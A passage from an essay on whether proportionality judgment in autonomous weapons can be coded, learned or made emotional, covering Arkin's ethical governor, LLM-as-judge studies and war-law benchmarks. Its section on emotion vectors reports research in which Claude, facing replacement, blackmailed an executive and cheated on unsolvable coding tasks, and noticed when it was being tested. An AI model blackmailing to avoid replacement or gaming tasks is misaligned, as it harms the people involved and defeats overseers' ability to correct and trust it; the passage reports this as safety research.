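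Even for those weapons, step 2 is less secure than it looks when the judgment concerns proportionality. If good judges can see the right answer without being able to write it down, they should mostly agree, but the academics and officers did not. A defender of McDowell could reply that few of them were good judges, or that a written scenario leaves out what a good judge would notice. But close cases may also have no single right answer. If so, a written rule cannot miss it, and the dispute is over who gets to choose. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the person deciding. That may be a good way to choose commanders, but it does not supply the coefficient.

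### Whether the law should be codable

In *Double Elevation* (2020), the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos makes a similar argument about law. He complains that lawyers writing about autonomous weapons mostly take the rules as given and ask whether a machine could comply with them, now or later. On that approach, no objection remains once engineers can code a rule. Michael Schmitt and Major Schauss had already expressed the rules of distinction and proportionality mathematically in 2019, although they meant to inform operators' choices and warned against reducing targeting to "mechanical deterministic calculations".

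Kalpouzos relies on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began attacking AI research in the 1960s. Dreyfus argued that people recognise what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs, feelings and a culture, and that nobody could turn all of this into symbols for a computer. Kalpouzos infers that a legal rule becomes "counterfeit" once someone detaches it from the people who apply it, and he worries that people will then defer to the counterfeit. He quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who worries more about people becoming "slaves of stupid computers" than about superintelligent ones.

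Kalpouzos argues that people who apply proportionality also take responsibility for the violence their society commits, and that they give up that responsibility when they hand the decision to a formula. He cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who says that lawyers disagree about proportionality because they disagree about substance, not because the wording is vague. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to code the rule, since better drafting cannot settle how to weigh a civilian's life against a bridge.

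The article conflates the claim that nobody can reduce the law of war to an algorithm with the claim that nobody should. The first claim relies heavily on Dreyfus. Kalpouzos wrote in 2020 that AI had failed at everything beyond mechanical tasks and could never succeed, but the statement about its record is no longer true. The second claim is a proposal about how lawyers ought to think. It does not depend on what machines can do, but it also cannot show that coding the law is impossible, and Kalpouzos admits that parts of mainstream legal thinking are comfortable with the idea. He doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would succeed, and he thinks keeping a person in the loop may achieve little because people who rely on AI can end up judging mechanically themselves.

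The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate the law's application. Automation is attractive because a coded rule treats like cases alike and makes no exceptions for friends. But MacIntosh distinguishes the view that law consists of unambiguous rules, whose application is never controversial, from the view that it does not. A ban on attacking hospitals comes fairly close to being an unambiguous rule, but even people who know the proportionality rule well disagree about how to apply it.

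### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist, tried to turn the law into working code. With army funding, he and his colleagues built a program they called an ethical governor and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires, and blocks any attack that fails its checks.

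The governor receives the proposed attack, the sensor readings and mission details such as the zones where the aircraft may fire. It can also receive outside intelligence about the target. The sensor software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and gives the label a certainty score. Someone sets the required level of certainty before the mission. The governor converts this evidence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility".

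The governor then checks the prohibitions. Those from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires special authorisation. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that say when forces may fire on a particular mission. Each prohibition is a logical condition. The one protecting cultural property applies if the software has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none does, it checks for an order that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and withholds fire if there isn't one. This requirement is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack many targets without being ordered to. Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that fairly simple logic is enough for such work because the material is "so explicit in many cases".

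To judge proportionality, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points, estimating the damage to buildings and the casualties from each. It discards any release point that would break a prohibition and keeps the one that does the least damage. It then uses a table to look up how much collateral damage the target's military necessity score justifies. A score of 1 justifies none, 2 a low level, 3 or 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. If the expected damage is too great for the score, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if every weapon fails, it withholds fire. The researchers made up the values in the table for the demonstration.

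In one test the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another test the aircraft found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The necessity score was only 2. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings and approved the strike, even though the blast might kill the people in the taxi.

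One prohibition was enough to decide the funeral case. The taxi case required weighing the target against the possible deaths, and the researchers had done this beforehand by deciding that possible deaths in a taxi counted as low collateral damage and that a target with a score of 2 justified that level of damage. The order in which the governor searches for a weapon also reflects a choice. It tries a less effective weapon only when the table rules out a more effective one, so it never compared the bomb with a small missile that was less likely to destroy the convoy but would have endangered fewer people.

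The governor also depends on correct labels. At the checkpoint, most of the problem is deciding whether the man is attacking or surrendering, and the governor applies its rules only after the sensor software has classified him. Arkin lists reliable recognition as an unsolved problem, along with turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that people who hand in such projects get "little or no feedback".

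### One strike and two exchange rates

An invented example shows how much depends on a table like Arkin's. A commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher parked beside a house. The commander's staff expect the strike to kill three civilians, and they score the launcher's military advantage at 8 out of 10. The weapon's software allows a strike only if

advantage ≥ k × expected civilian deaths,

where k is the exchange rate, the number of points of advantage needed to justify one death.

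- If k is 2, the strike needs 2 × 3 = 6 points. The launcher scores 8, so the weapon fires.
- If k is 4, the strike needs 4 × 3 = 12 points. The launcher still scores 8, so the weapon withholds fire.

The launcher, the house and the three people are the same in both calculations. The answer changes when k passes 8/3 (about 2.7), and no sensor can detect whether the correct rate is higher or lower than that. The law does not set a rate, and the experts in the experiment could not agree on one.

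The choice of which harms to count can also change the answer. Suppose the strike would also break a sewer and make children at a nearby kindergarten ill. Experts at the ICRC meeting disagreed about a similar case. One thought it absurd to count damage to the pipe but not the children's illness, while a few others would count only the risk of death. The experts also disagreed about whether to count serious mental harm, such as post-traumatic stress disorder. If the programmer treats the illness as equivalent to two more deaths, the strike needs 2 × 5 = 10 points even at the lower exchange rate, and the weapon does not fire.

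A person, perhaps a programmer, a military lawyer or a general, made each of these choices, possibly months before the launcher arrived. So the decision still contains human judgment, because the machine applies the result of those earlier choices. If American and Israeli officers each set the rate for their own weapons, those weapons might treat the same family differently.

Moving the judgment earlier has advantages. People who set a rate in an office have time to think, can consult lawyers, and are not under fire. They also leave a record, so an investigator can find out who approved the rate, which makes it easier to hold someone answerable.

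But whoever sets k has not seen the house and is judging a whole class of cases, whereas human judgment is about the particular one. A commander watching the launcher might notice that it has run out of rockets, or that the family is loading a car and will be gone in ten minutes. The programmer can write a rule for each of these possibilities, but only after thinking of it.

### Where rules may be good enough

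Arkin argues that machines following written rules need only behave better than real soldiers, who are fallible. In the 2006 army survey, just under 10% of soldiers and Marines said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Although they reported having had ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines said they had faced ethical situations where they did not know how to respond. A machine could at least follow the rules of engagement as written, and clear rules might have covered some of the situations that confused the troops.

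Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who still attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, because people are slow and miss things, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. It would be hard to tell civilians to prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and timing, and that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. Their main reply is a separate argument that fighters must also act for the right reasons.

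This defence of rules works where people agree on what counts as a mistake, such as shooting a prisoner or bombing a hospital that only treats the wounded. It also works for grossly disproportionate attacks, since the ICTY committee expected reasonable commanders to agree about many of those. It does not work for close proportionality cases, because without an agreed answer nobody can judge whether the machine or the soldier makes fewer mistakes. A machine would at least be consistent, and the experiment suggests that human commanders are not. But if the rate is too lenient, every weapon that uses it will be too lenient, whereas a strict commander may partly make up for a lax one.

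Another reply is that armies already put numbers on civilian deaths. Before a planned strike, staff may use a collateral damage estimate to predict deaths, injuries and damage. An army can also set an approval threshold, so that a strike expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians needs a more senior officer's permission. If officers already work this way, a machine that uses numbers may seem like a small change.

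That is largely right for the harm side of the comparison. Estimating how far a blast will reach is a technical task, and a machine may well do it better. But some experts at the ICRC meeting noted that the estimates leave out mental harm and do not distinguish between types of physical injury, so a light wound and a lost leg may count the same. The estimates also don't measure the value of the target. An approval threshold determines who makes the decision, and a strike below it can still be unlawful if the target hardly matters. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests that, because nobody agrees on the right number, armies should concentrate on the steps they take before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. A threshold that sends hard cases to a senior officer fits that suggestion. But if officers treat every strike below the threshold as automatically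 acceptable, they are already applying a coded rule, and the objection to the machine applies to them too.

Rules work best in narrow settings. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher critical of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and Respect* that the case for allowing them "in specific restricted domains" is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, although he still finds such targeting ethically problematic. Restriction helps because, if a strike will harm no civilians, the disagreement over the exchange rate k in the rocket launcher formula no longer matters, since k × 0 is zero whatever k is. Arkin's table likewise allows a strike without collateral damage at every level of necessity. A ship's gun firing at a missile over empty sea comes close to this situation, and the decision to fire seems to require little judgment.

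But someone still has to decide whether the setting is narrow enough and notice when it changes. The crew of the Vincennes were also defending a ship at sea, and they mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. Over a city, even a correctly identified missile can drop debris on people when a defence system destroys it, so the number of expected deaths is no longer zero.

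## Learning judgment from examples

Arkin's governor can apply only the rules that somebody wrote into it. Most current AI systems instead learn patterns from a very large number of examples, and nobody has to put those patterns into words. This weakens the argument from codifiability, which assumes that a machine needs a complete rulebook. People acquire much of their judgment in a similar way. Law students, for example, read hundreds of decided cases, and few good judges could write down everything they learned from them.

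### From examples to an answer

Suppose an army wanted a program that could tell whether someone approaching a checkpoint is surrendering. Its engineers might proceed like this:

1. They collect 100,000 recordings of people approaching checkpoints, and experienced soldiers label each one "surrendering", "attacking" or "neither".
2. The program turns a recording into numbers, combines them using millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces a probability for each label. The weights start out random, so the first probabilities are useless.
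3. Training software compares the probabilities with the soldiers' label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It goes through all the recordings many times.
4. The engineers test the program on recordings that they kept out of the training.
5. At the checkpoint, the program does the same arithmetic on the live picture and reports, say, an 80% probability that the man is surrendering.

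Nobody gave the system a definition of surrender at any step. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns in much the same way. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including court judgments and arguments about right and wrong. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output.

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, argues that this kind of learning suits the judgments people find hardest to explain. Most people can recognise unreasonable behaviour but can't say how they do it, just as they can't easily explain how they tie their shoelaces. Arbel argues that this is because these judgments depend on many details of the situation in complicated ways. A program can sometimes learn a pattern that is too complicated for anyone to write down.

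A defender of the codifiability argument could reply that a trained program is still a set of instructions. That is true, since a person with no judgment could work through the arithmetic by hand, given endless time. But if the program's decisions matched a good judge's, judgment would be codifiable after all, in a code that nobody wrote or can read. If "codifiable" covers only rules that a person could write, then the program would match a good judge even though judgment is not codifiable. Either way, one of the argument's premises would fail. The program may not match a good judge in every case, however, because McDowell's warning about written rules also applies to learned patterns, and cases may turn up in which they give the wrong answer.

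If every recording comes from a desert, the checkpoint program may do badly in snow, where people wear gloves and heavy coats, and still report a high probability. If most of the recorded surrenders happened by day and most of the attacks at night, the program may learn to tell them apart by the light, and the test in step 4 won't expose this if the test recordings have the same pattern. The labels record what soldiers believed, so if the soldiers often mistook farmers for attackers, the program will learn to do the same.

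Language models can also give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may have little to do with how the models reached the answers. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called this an obstacle to AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, described in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their decisions in public and how they actually reach them.

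### The war-crimes appeal

In the best-known comparison between a language model and real judges, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for people. Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real case from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to *AI jako soudce*, in the Czech magazine Computertrends, GPT-4o received the facts, the legal materials, the relevant statute and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling.

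The experiment varied whether the lower court's ruling followed or conflicted with precedent, and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. This gave four versions of the same appeal. If decisions change when only the portrayal of the defendant changes, sympathy must be influencing them.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges responded to the defendant's portrayal and much less to precedent. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran call this approach formalist, meaning that the decision follows only the legal materials.

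The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. Among other things, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. Even when GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's sympathetic features, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The human sample is small, with about eight judges for each version of a single case. The failed prompts also don't show that formalism is built into GPT-4o's architecture, because Posner and Saran changed only the instructions and never retrained the model on different examples. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had the model Claude draft and then lightly edited, nevertheless describes formalism as deeply embedded in that architecture.

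Posner's lecture offers a better explanation. Models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant will rarely say so in the opinion, so a model trained on opinions learns how judges justify their decisions and very little about what moved them. If this is right, a developer might change the model's behaviour by training it on how judges voted, along with facts about the defendants, but would have to choose which judges to copy. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a project of roughly this kind, which trains some models on the past decisions of individual judges and another on the decisions of many.

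### Rules, standards and newer models

A legal rule states its conditions in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard leaves more to the person applying it, as when a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time. Posner and Saran tested the difference in a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, by running an experiment on the newer GPT-5 that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, which the Lawtee blog outlines in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a crash, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard.

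Computertrends gives these results:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The difference between models suggests that formalism depends partly on competence. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance at choosing between two states' laws, while OpenAI's later GPT-5 made no mistakes.

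The judges departed from the law in nearly half of their decisions, though this time apparently not out of sympathy for one of the parties. Some of these departures were plain errors, since the judges made mistakes even when a clear rule applied. Posner and Saran counted every departure as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may depart from the law deliberately to avoid a result that seems wrong. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, although the difference was not statistically significant.

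### Whether consistency is a merit

One reading of these experiments is that the models treated like cases alike, as the law requires of everyone. Two passengers with the same injuries should not get different results because they were assigned different judges. A war criminal's pleasant manner does not help the victims, and a court that gives weight to it treats like cases differently.

Posner and Saran lean towards the other reading, that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad decision. Posner asked the lecture audience whether they would want law students to be judges. If experienced judges are better than students, and GPT-4o decides like a student, the model presumably lacks something that judges gain from experience.

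The comparison with students does not show that experienced judges are wise to depart from the law. They may be better judges because they run a trial well or can tell when a witness is lying, and despite their response to a likeable defendant. To show that their departures are wise, someone would have to compare cases in which judges departed from the law with cases in which they should have, and neither experiment did that. Posner and Saran acknowledge that whether GPT-4o was the better or the worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what law is.

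The experiments also show little about human judgment in the sense of weighing matters that no rule settles. In the appeal, precedent pointed to an answer, and the experiments tested whether anything else would override it. A model that follows precedent might do almost anything in a case that has none.

Consistency has a drawback in war that it doesn't have in a dispute about a car accident. The law of war limits whom soldiers may attack, but it seldom obliges them to attack. A soldier who sees an enemy fighter washing in a stream may lawfully shoot him or let him go. A perfectly formalist weapon would prevent unlawful acts such as shooting a prisoner in anger, but if its orders were to attack every lawful target, it would also rule out sparing the fighter in the stream.

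### Reasonable conduct

The most relevant tests use standards with no single right answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how long a traffic stop should take or how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. They asked each model each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, of whom about half gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one.

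The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but the distribution of answers differed measurably on 23 of the 25 questions. On 20 the spread differed, usually because the models agreed with each other much more than people did. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours. Some typical answers also differed substantially:

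| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes apply a standard as if it were a fixed rule, and that their answers lean towards governments and companies. Some of this may be because the models reproduced legal figures while the public gave opinions. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and many US states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models' answers were generally uniform, but on the detention question they varied more than people's answers did.

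The models' overall pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, so the test measures first impressions. The participants did not deliberate much either, since they took under seven minutes on average for the whole survey.

Arbel's experiments test more than whether the answers match. One of them repeats a study by Christopher Jaeger, in which people read about accidents and rated how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. Jaeger varied whether the precaution was common and whether it was expensive. Economic theories of negligence emphasise cost, but Jaeger's participants gave weight to whether the precaution was common and almost none to its cost.

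Arbel put the same cases to twelve models and collected about 5,600 usable answers. Each session presented only one version of the facts, so the model could not infer the experiment's purpose. As people had, most of the models judged someone more harshly for skipping a common precaution, and the precaution's cost made no significant difference. Because legal textbooks stress cost, Arbel thinks the models had learned how ordinary people judge and were not simply repeating legal doctrine.

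However, the sizes of the effects differed between people and models. When the precaution was common, people's ratings rose by about 5 points on a 21-point scale, while the closest model's rose by 2.6. Arbel had told these models to play invented people with detailed biographies. Without the biographies, the closest model's ratings rose by 4.6. Arbel argues that the direction of an effect matters more than its size, which is fair for a researcher studying which factors people consider. But a court or a weapon has to reach a decision, and a system that uses all the right factors can still decide wrongly if it gives one of them half the proper weight.

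Another worry is that irrelevant changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) finds that models' interpretations of legal texts are unstable and differ from people's. It also describes earlier work by Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions and found the models unreliable. So even a model that ignores how likeable the defendant is may be inconsistent, because its answer may depend on how a clerk phrased the question.

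When experts judge the quality of legal argument, models can do very well. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Salinas (2026) explains that law teachers reward students for arguing both sides of a new case well. Arguing both sides is part of legal judgment, but the professors were grading explanations, and nobody had to decide a case and live with the result.

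### Tests on the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected buildings and strikes that might cause excessive civilian harm. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5% of cases. Compressing the small models to run faster reduced their compliance further, in one case to 7.5%. The small models' results matter for weapons because an enemy can jam communications, leaving a weapon with only the model it carries.

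The models that scored well on compliance also mentioned the relevant legal limit most often. Li and colleagues infer that most violations happened because the model failed to detect that a limit applied. Emotion may help people notice such limits by drawing their attention to what matters. On a separate score for tactical quality, all nine models did worse in insurgencies and other irregular conflicts than in wars between states. Claude's score fell from 0.93 in interstate wars to 0.75 in the least conventional conflicts, where fighters are hard to tell from civilians.

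The compliance scores are limited evidence of how well the models judge proportionality. Military law experts turned the principle into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. All three were also among the nine models being tested. More fundamentally, the scores reflect agreement with the experts who wrote the checklists. De Wijze and colleagues found that experts disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable, so another panel might have written a checklist that produced different scores.

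*WARBENCH* asked for one recommendation at a time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had models run a simulated conflict over 14 turns, with 30 simulations for each model. LLaMA-3.1 attacked a purely civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Average expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves acceptably on a single question may therefore behave worse in a long campaign.

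These are older models, and the set-up may have pushed them towards violence, because half of the 30 available actions were attacks. The study also had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were worse than officers would have been. *WARBENCH* can't show this either.

### Matching people and judging well

A high score on any of these tests shows that a model's answers matched those that some group of people gave or approved. Judging a new case well is a different task, and how strongly the score suggests that the model can do it depends on the case.

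A program's test results are fairly good evidence of its judgment when there is a fact to get right. For example, investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether a man at a checkpoint was surrendering. Engineers could compare the program's and the soldiers' judgments with what turned out to be true, and could test them on places, seasons and tactics missing from the training recordings. If the program still did better than the soldiers, that would justify some trust in it, although the next situation might differ in a way nobody thought to test.

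But the tests leave out much of the work at a checkpoint. Posner and Saran's model received a written file, and the models in *WARBENCH* received a written scenario, so a person had already decided which facts were worth mentioning. Paar (2026) argues that judges need social skills to establish facts in the first place, and that AI lacks them. The second claim may prove too strong as models improve at interpreting video and speech, but scores on written cases can't show whether models have these skills.

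Agreement with people is much weaker evidence when the question is how to weigh one thing against another. Suppose an army trains a model on its officers' past decisions about strikes, including some like the one on the rocket launcher beside the house. The model will learn something that works like an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian deaths, even though nobody enters one. A model trained on strict officers' decisions may spare the launcher, while one trained on lenient officers' decisions may destroy it. Both could match their own officers perfectly on the test, because training reproduces a group's answer to how much a civilian's life should count without showing that the answer is right.

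Learning also makes the exchange rate harder to inspect than in a table like Arkin's, because a trained model encodes it across millions or billions of weights. An investigator could estimate the rate by running many hypothetical strikes through the model and seeing where its decisions change, as Arbel did with precautions. But the investigator might find that no one chose it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises an objection that better scores could not answer. Even if a system predicted exactly how a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations between things like patterns of wording in legal texts, without considering the case as a judge does. This matters to someone who cares only about outcomes if the correlations might fail in an unfamiliar case, but it matters to someone who holds the process reading of premise 1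 even if the correlations never fail.

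## Building emotion into machines

A trained model can reproduce many patterns in human judgment. Someone can accept this and still defend premise 3, that nobody can install emotion, or judgment that depends on it, in a machine. They can argue that the model has learned what people decide but lacks whatever moved them to decide it. Whether they are right depends on what counts as having an emotion.

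Emotions have several components, as Nerantzi (2025) explains in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* If the soldier at the checkpoint is afraid, the soldier judges the man dangerous, has a racing heart, feels dread, tenses visibly, stares at the piece of metal and wants to shoot or take cover. A machine might have some of these components without the others, so "installing emotion" could mean at least four things:

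- recognising emotion in others, as when a program reports that the man looks terrified
- expressing emotion, as when a loudspeaker pleads with him to stop
- having a functional emotion, an internal state that affects attention and choice as an emotion does, whether or not the machine feels anything
- having a felt emotion, an experience that it is like something to undergo

### Recognising and expressing emotion

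Language models do well on tests of emotional knowledge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. In this field, emotional intelligence covers the causes, expression and regulation of emotions, according to *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about the research.

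ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test, and 467 people took the old and new versions. The two versions differed only slightly in qualities such as clarity and realism, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of human emotions.

The human average came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the people and the models were not tested side by side. The test questions also describe each situation clearly, whereas a weapon at a checkpoint would have to interpret a distant face through a camera. Still, the result refutes the claim that a machine can't identify what people are likely to feel.

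Even people can know about an emotion without having it. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

Making a machine express emotion is easier still. Chatbots routinely apologise and express sympathy, and a weapon could play a recorded apology after every mistake without judging any better. Arkin, who worked on Sony's robot dog as well as on weapons, warns in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that artificial emotions can harm people by encouraging them to become attached to machines.

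### Arkin's artificial guilt

Arkin's simulated aircraft had an ethical governor, which blocked unlawful attacks before they happened, and an "ethical adaptor", which changed the aircraft's behaviour after an attack went wrong (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, 2016). The adaptor stored a number that the researchers call guilt, although they say the robot does not feel guilty.

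Criticism from a human operator raises the number, and so does the aircraft's own review of each strike. After firing, the aircraft uses its sensors and reports from troops on the ground to work out how much harm it did. If the harm was significantly worse than the governor had estimated, the program adds guilt using a formula adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

added guilt = a × (severity of the outcome − θ)

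Here θ is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission. The factor a depends on the mission's military necessity. In the tests, a was 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths added half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

Guilt can only rise during a mission. Each time guilt passes a threshold, the program disables more of the aircraft's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At maximum guilt it disables all of them, though the aircraft can still do reconnaissance. The weapons stay off until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility for doing so.

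In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building nearby. The program scored the outcome as follows:

| Outcome | Amount | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | infinite | 0 |
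| Civilian deaths | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The points added up to 77, and the factor for a medium-necessity mission reduced this to 57.75, which was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with a missile and again killed more civilians than predicted. The guilt score reached its maximum of 100, and the program disabled every weapon. Arkin and colleagues had picked the numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism could work.

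The mechanism works partly like human guilt, because the machine becomes more restrained after it causes harm. But the two deaths account for only 2 of the 77 points, while 50 come from the program's failure to allow for them. The restriction also differs from a soldier's conscience because an operator can remove it.

IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that software of this kind activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. Human guilt also comes afterwards, but people can anticipate it, so a soldier's dread of killing an innocent man affects him before he shoots. In Arkin's design, the governor is meant to prevent the first mistake.

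The adaptor does not model compassion because, according to Arkin and colleagues, there were too few models of it that they could program. They still argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war shows compassion, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. Their argument leaves out mercy beyond what the law requires, such as that of a soldier who spares an enemy fighter washing in a stream.

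### Emotion-like states in language models

Arkin's team had to write the guilt variable into their program, but training on human text can produce emotion-like states that nobody designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found such states in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that the states arise because a model learns to predict what comes next in a text. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so keeping track of a character's emotional state improves the model's predictions.

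They looked for these states in four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write about 1,200 short stories for each, showing the emotion without naming it.
2. They fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
3. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion. They call this pattern an emotion vector.
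4. They removed anything in the pattern that also showed up strongly in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers gave Claude messages that differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, the user said they had taken. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. This resembles one possible function of emotion in people, picking out what matters.

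Other teams have found similar structures. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that language models arrange emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, as people do in psychological studies. Wang and colleagues traced the parts of models that produce emotional language and changed the emotion in the output by intervening on those parts.

A pattern inside a model might have no effect on its behaviour, so the Anthropic team also added or subtracted the vectors while Claude was working, a technique called steering. In one fictional scenario, Claude was an email assistant that learned two things from a company's emails. The company was about to replace it, and the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers measured how often Claude blackmailed the executive:

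| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" amplified | 72% |
| "Calm" suppressed | 66% |
| "Desperate" suppressed | 0% |
| "Calm" amplified | 0% |

Suppressing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations. Nervousness seems to have restrained Claude, much as defenders of emotion say it restrains soldiers. Strongly amplifying anger instead led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage.

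The researchers saw a similar pattern when they gave Claude seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. As they moved from suppressing "desperate" to amplifying it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, notes that in some cases Claude's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated.

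The blackmail tests used an early version of the model because the final version was so good at recognising such scenarios as tests that it did not blackmail anyone. Steering is also artificial, although activation of the "desperate" vector rose without it when Claude kept failing at a programming task.

These states also differ from human emotions. They mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words Claude is processing at that moment, and Claude uses the same vectors for its own role, for the user and for characters in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting mood belonging to one speaker but found no convincing evidence of one. They conclude that Claude has functional emotions but do not infer that it feels anything.

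The results weaken premise 3 and one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons. Heyns and Arkin both listed freedom from panic and anger as an advantage of machines. That may be true of a program like the governor, but a weapon that relied on a language model might have picked up something like panic from human writing. Making a model warmer does not always improve its behavior either. When the researchers amplified the "loving" vector, Claude encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters.

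### Rules without feeling

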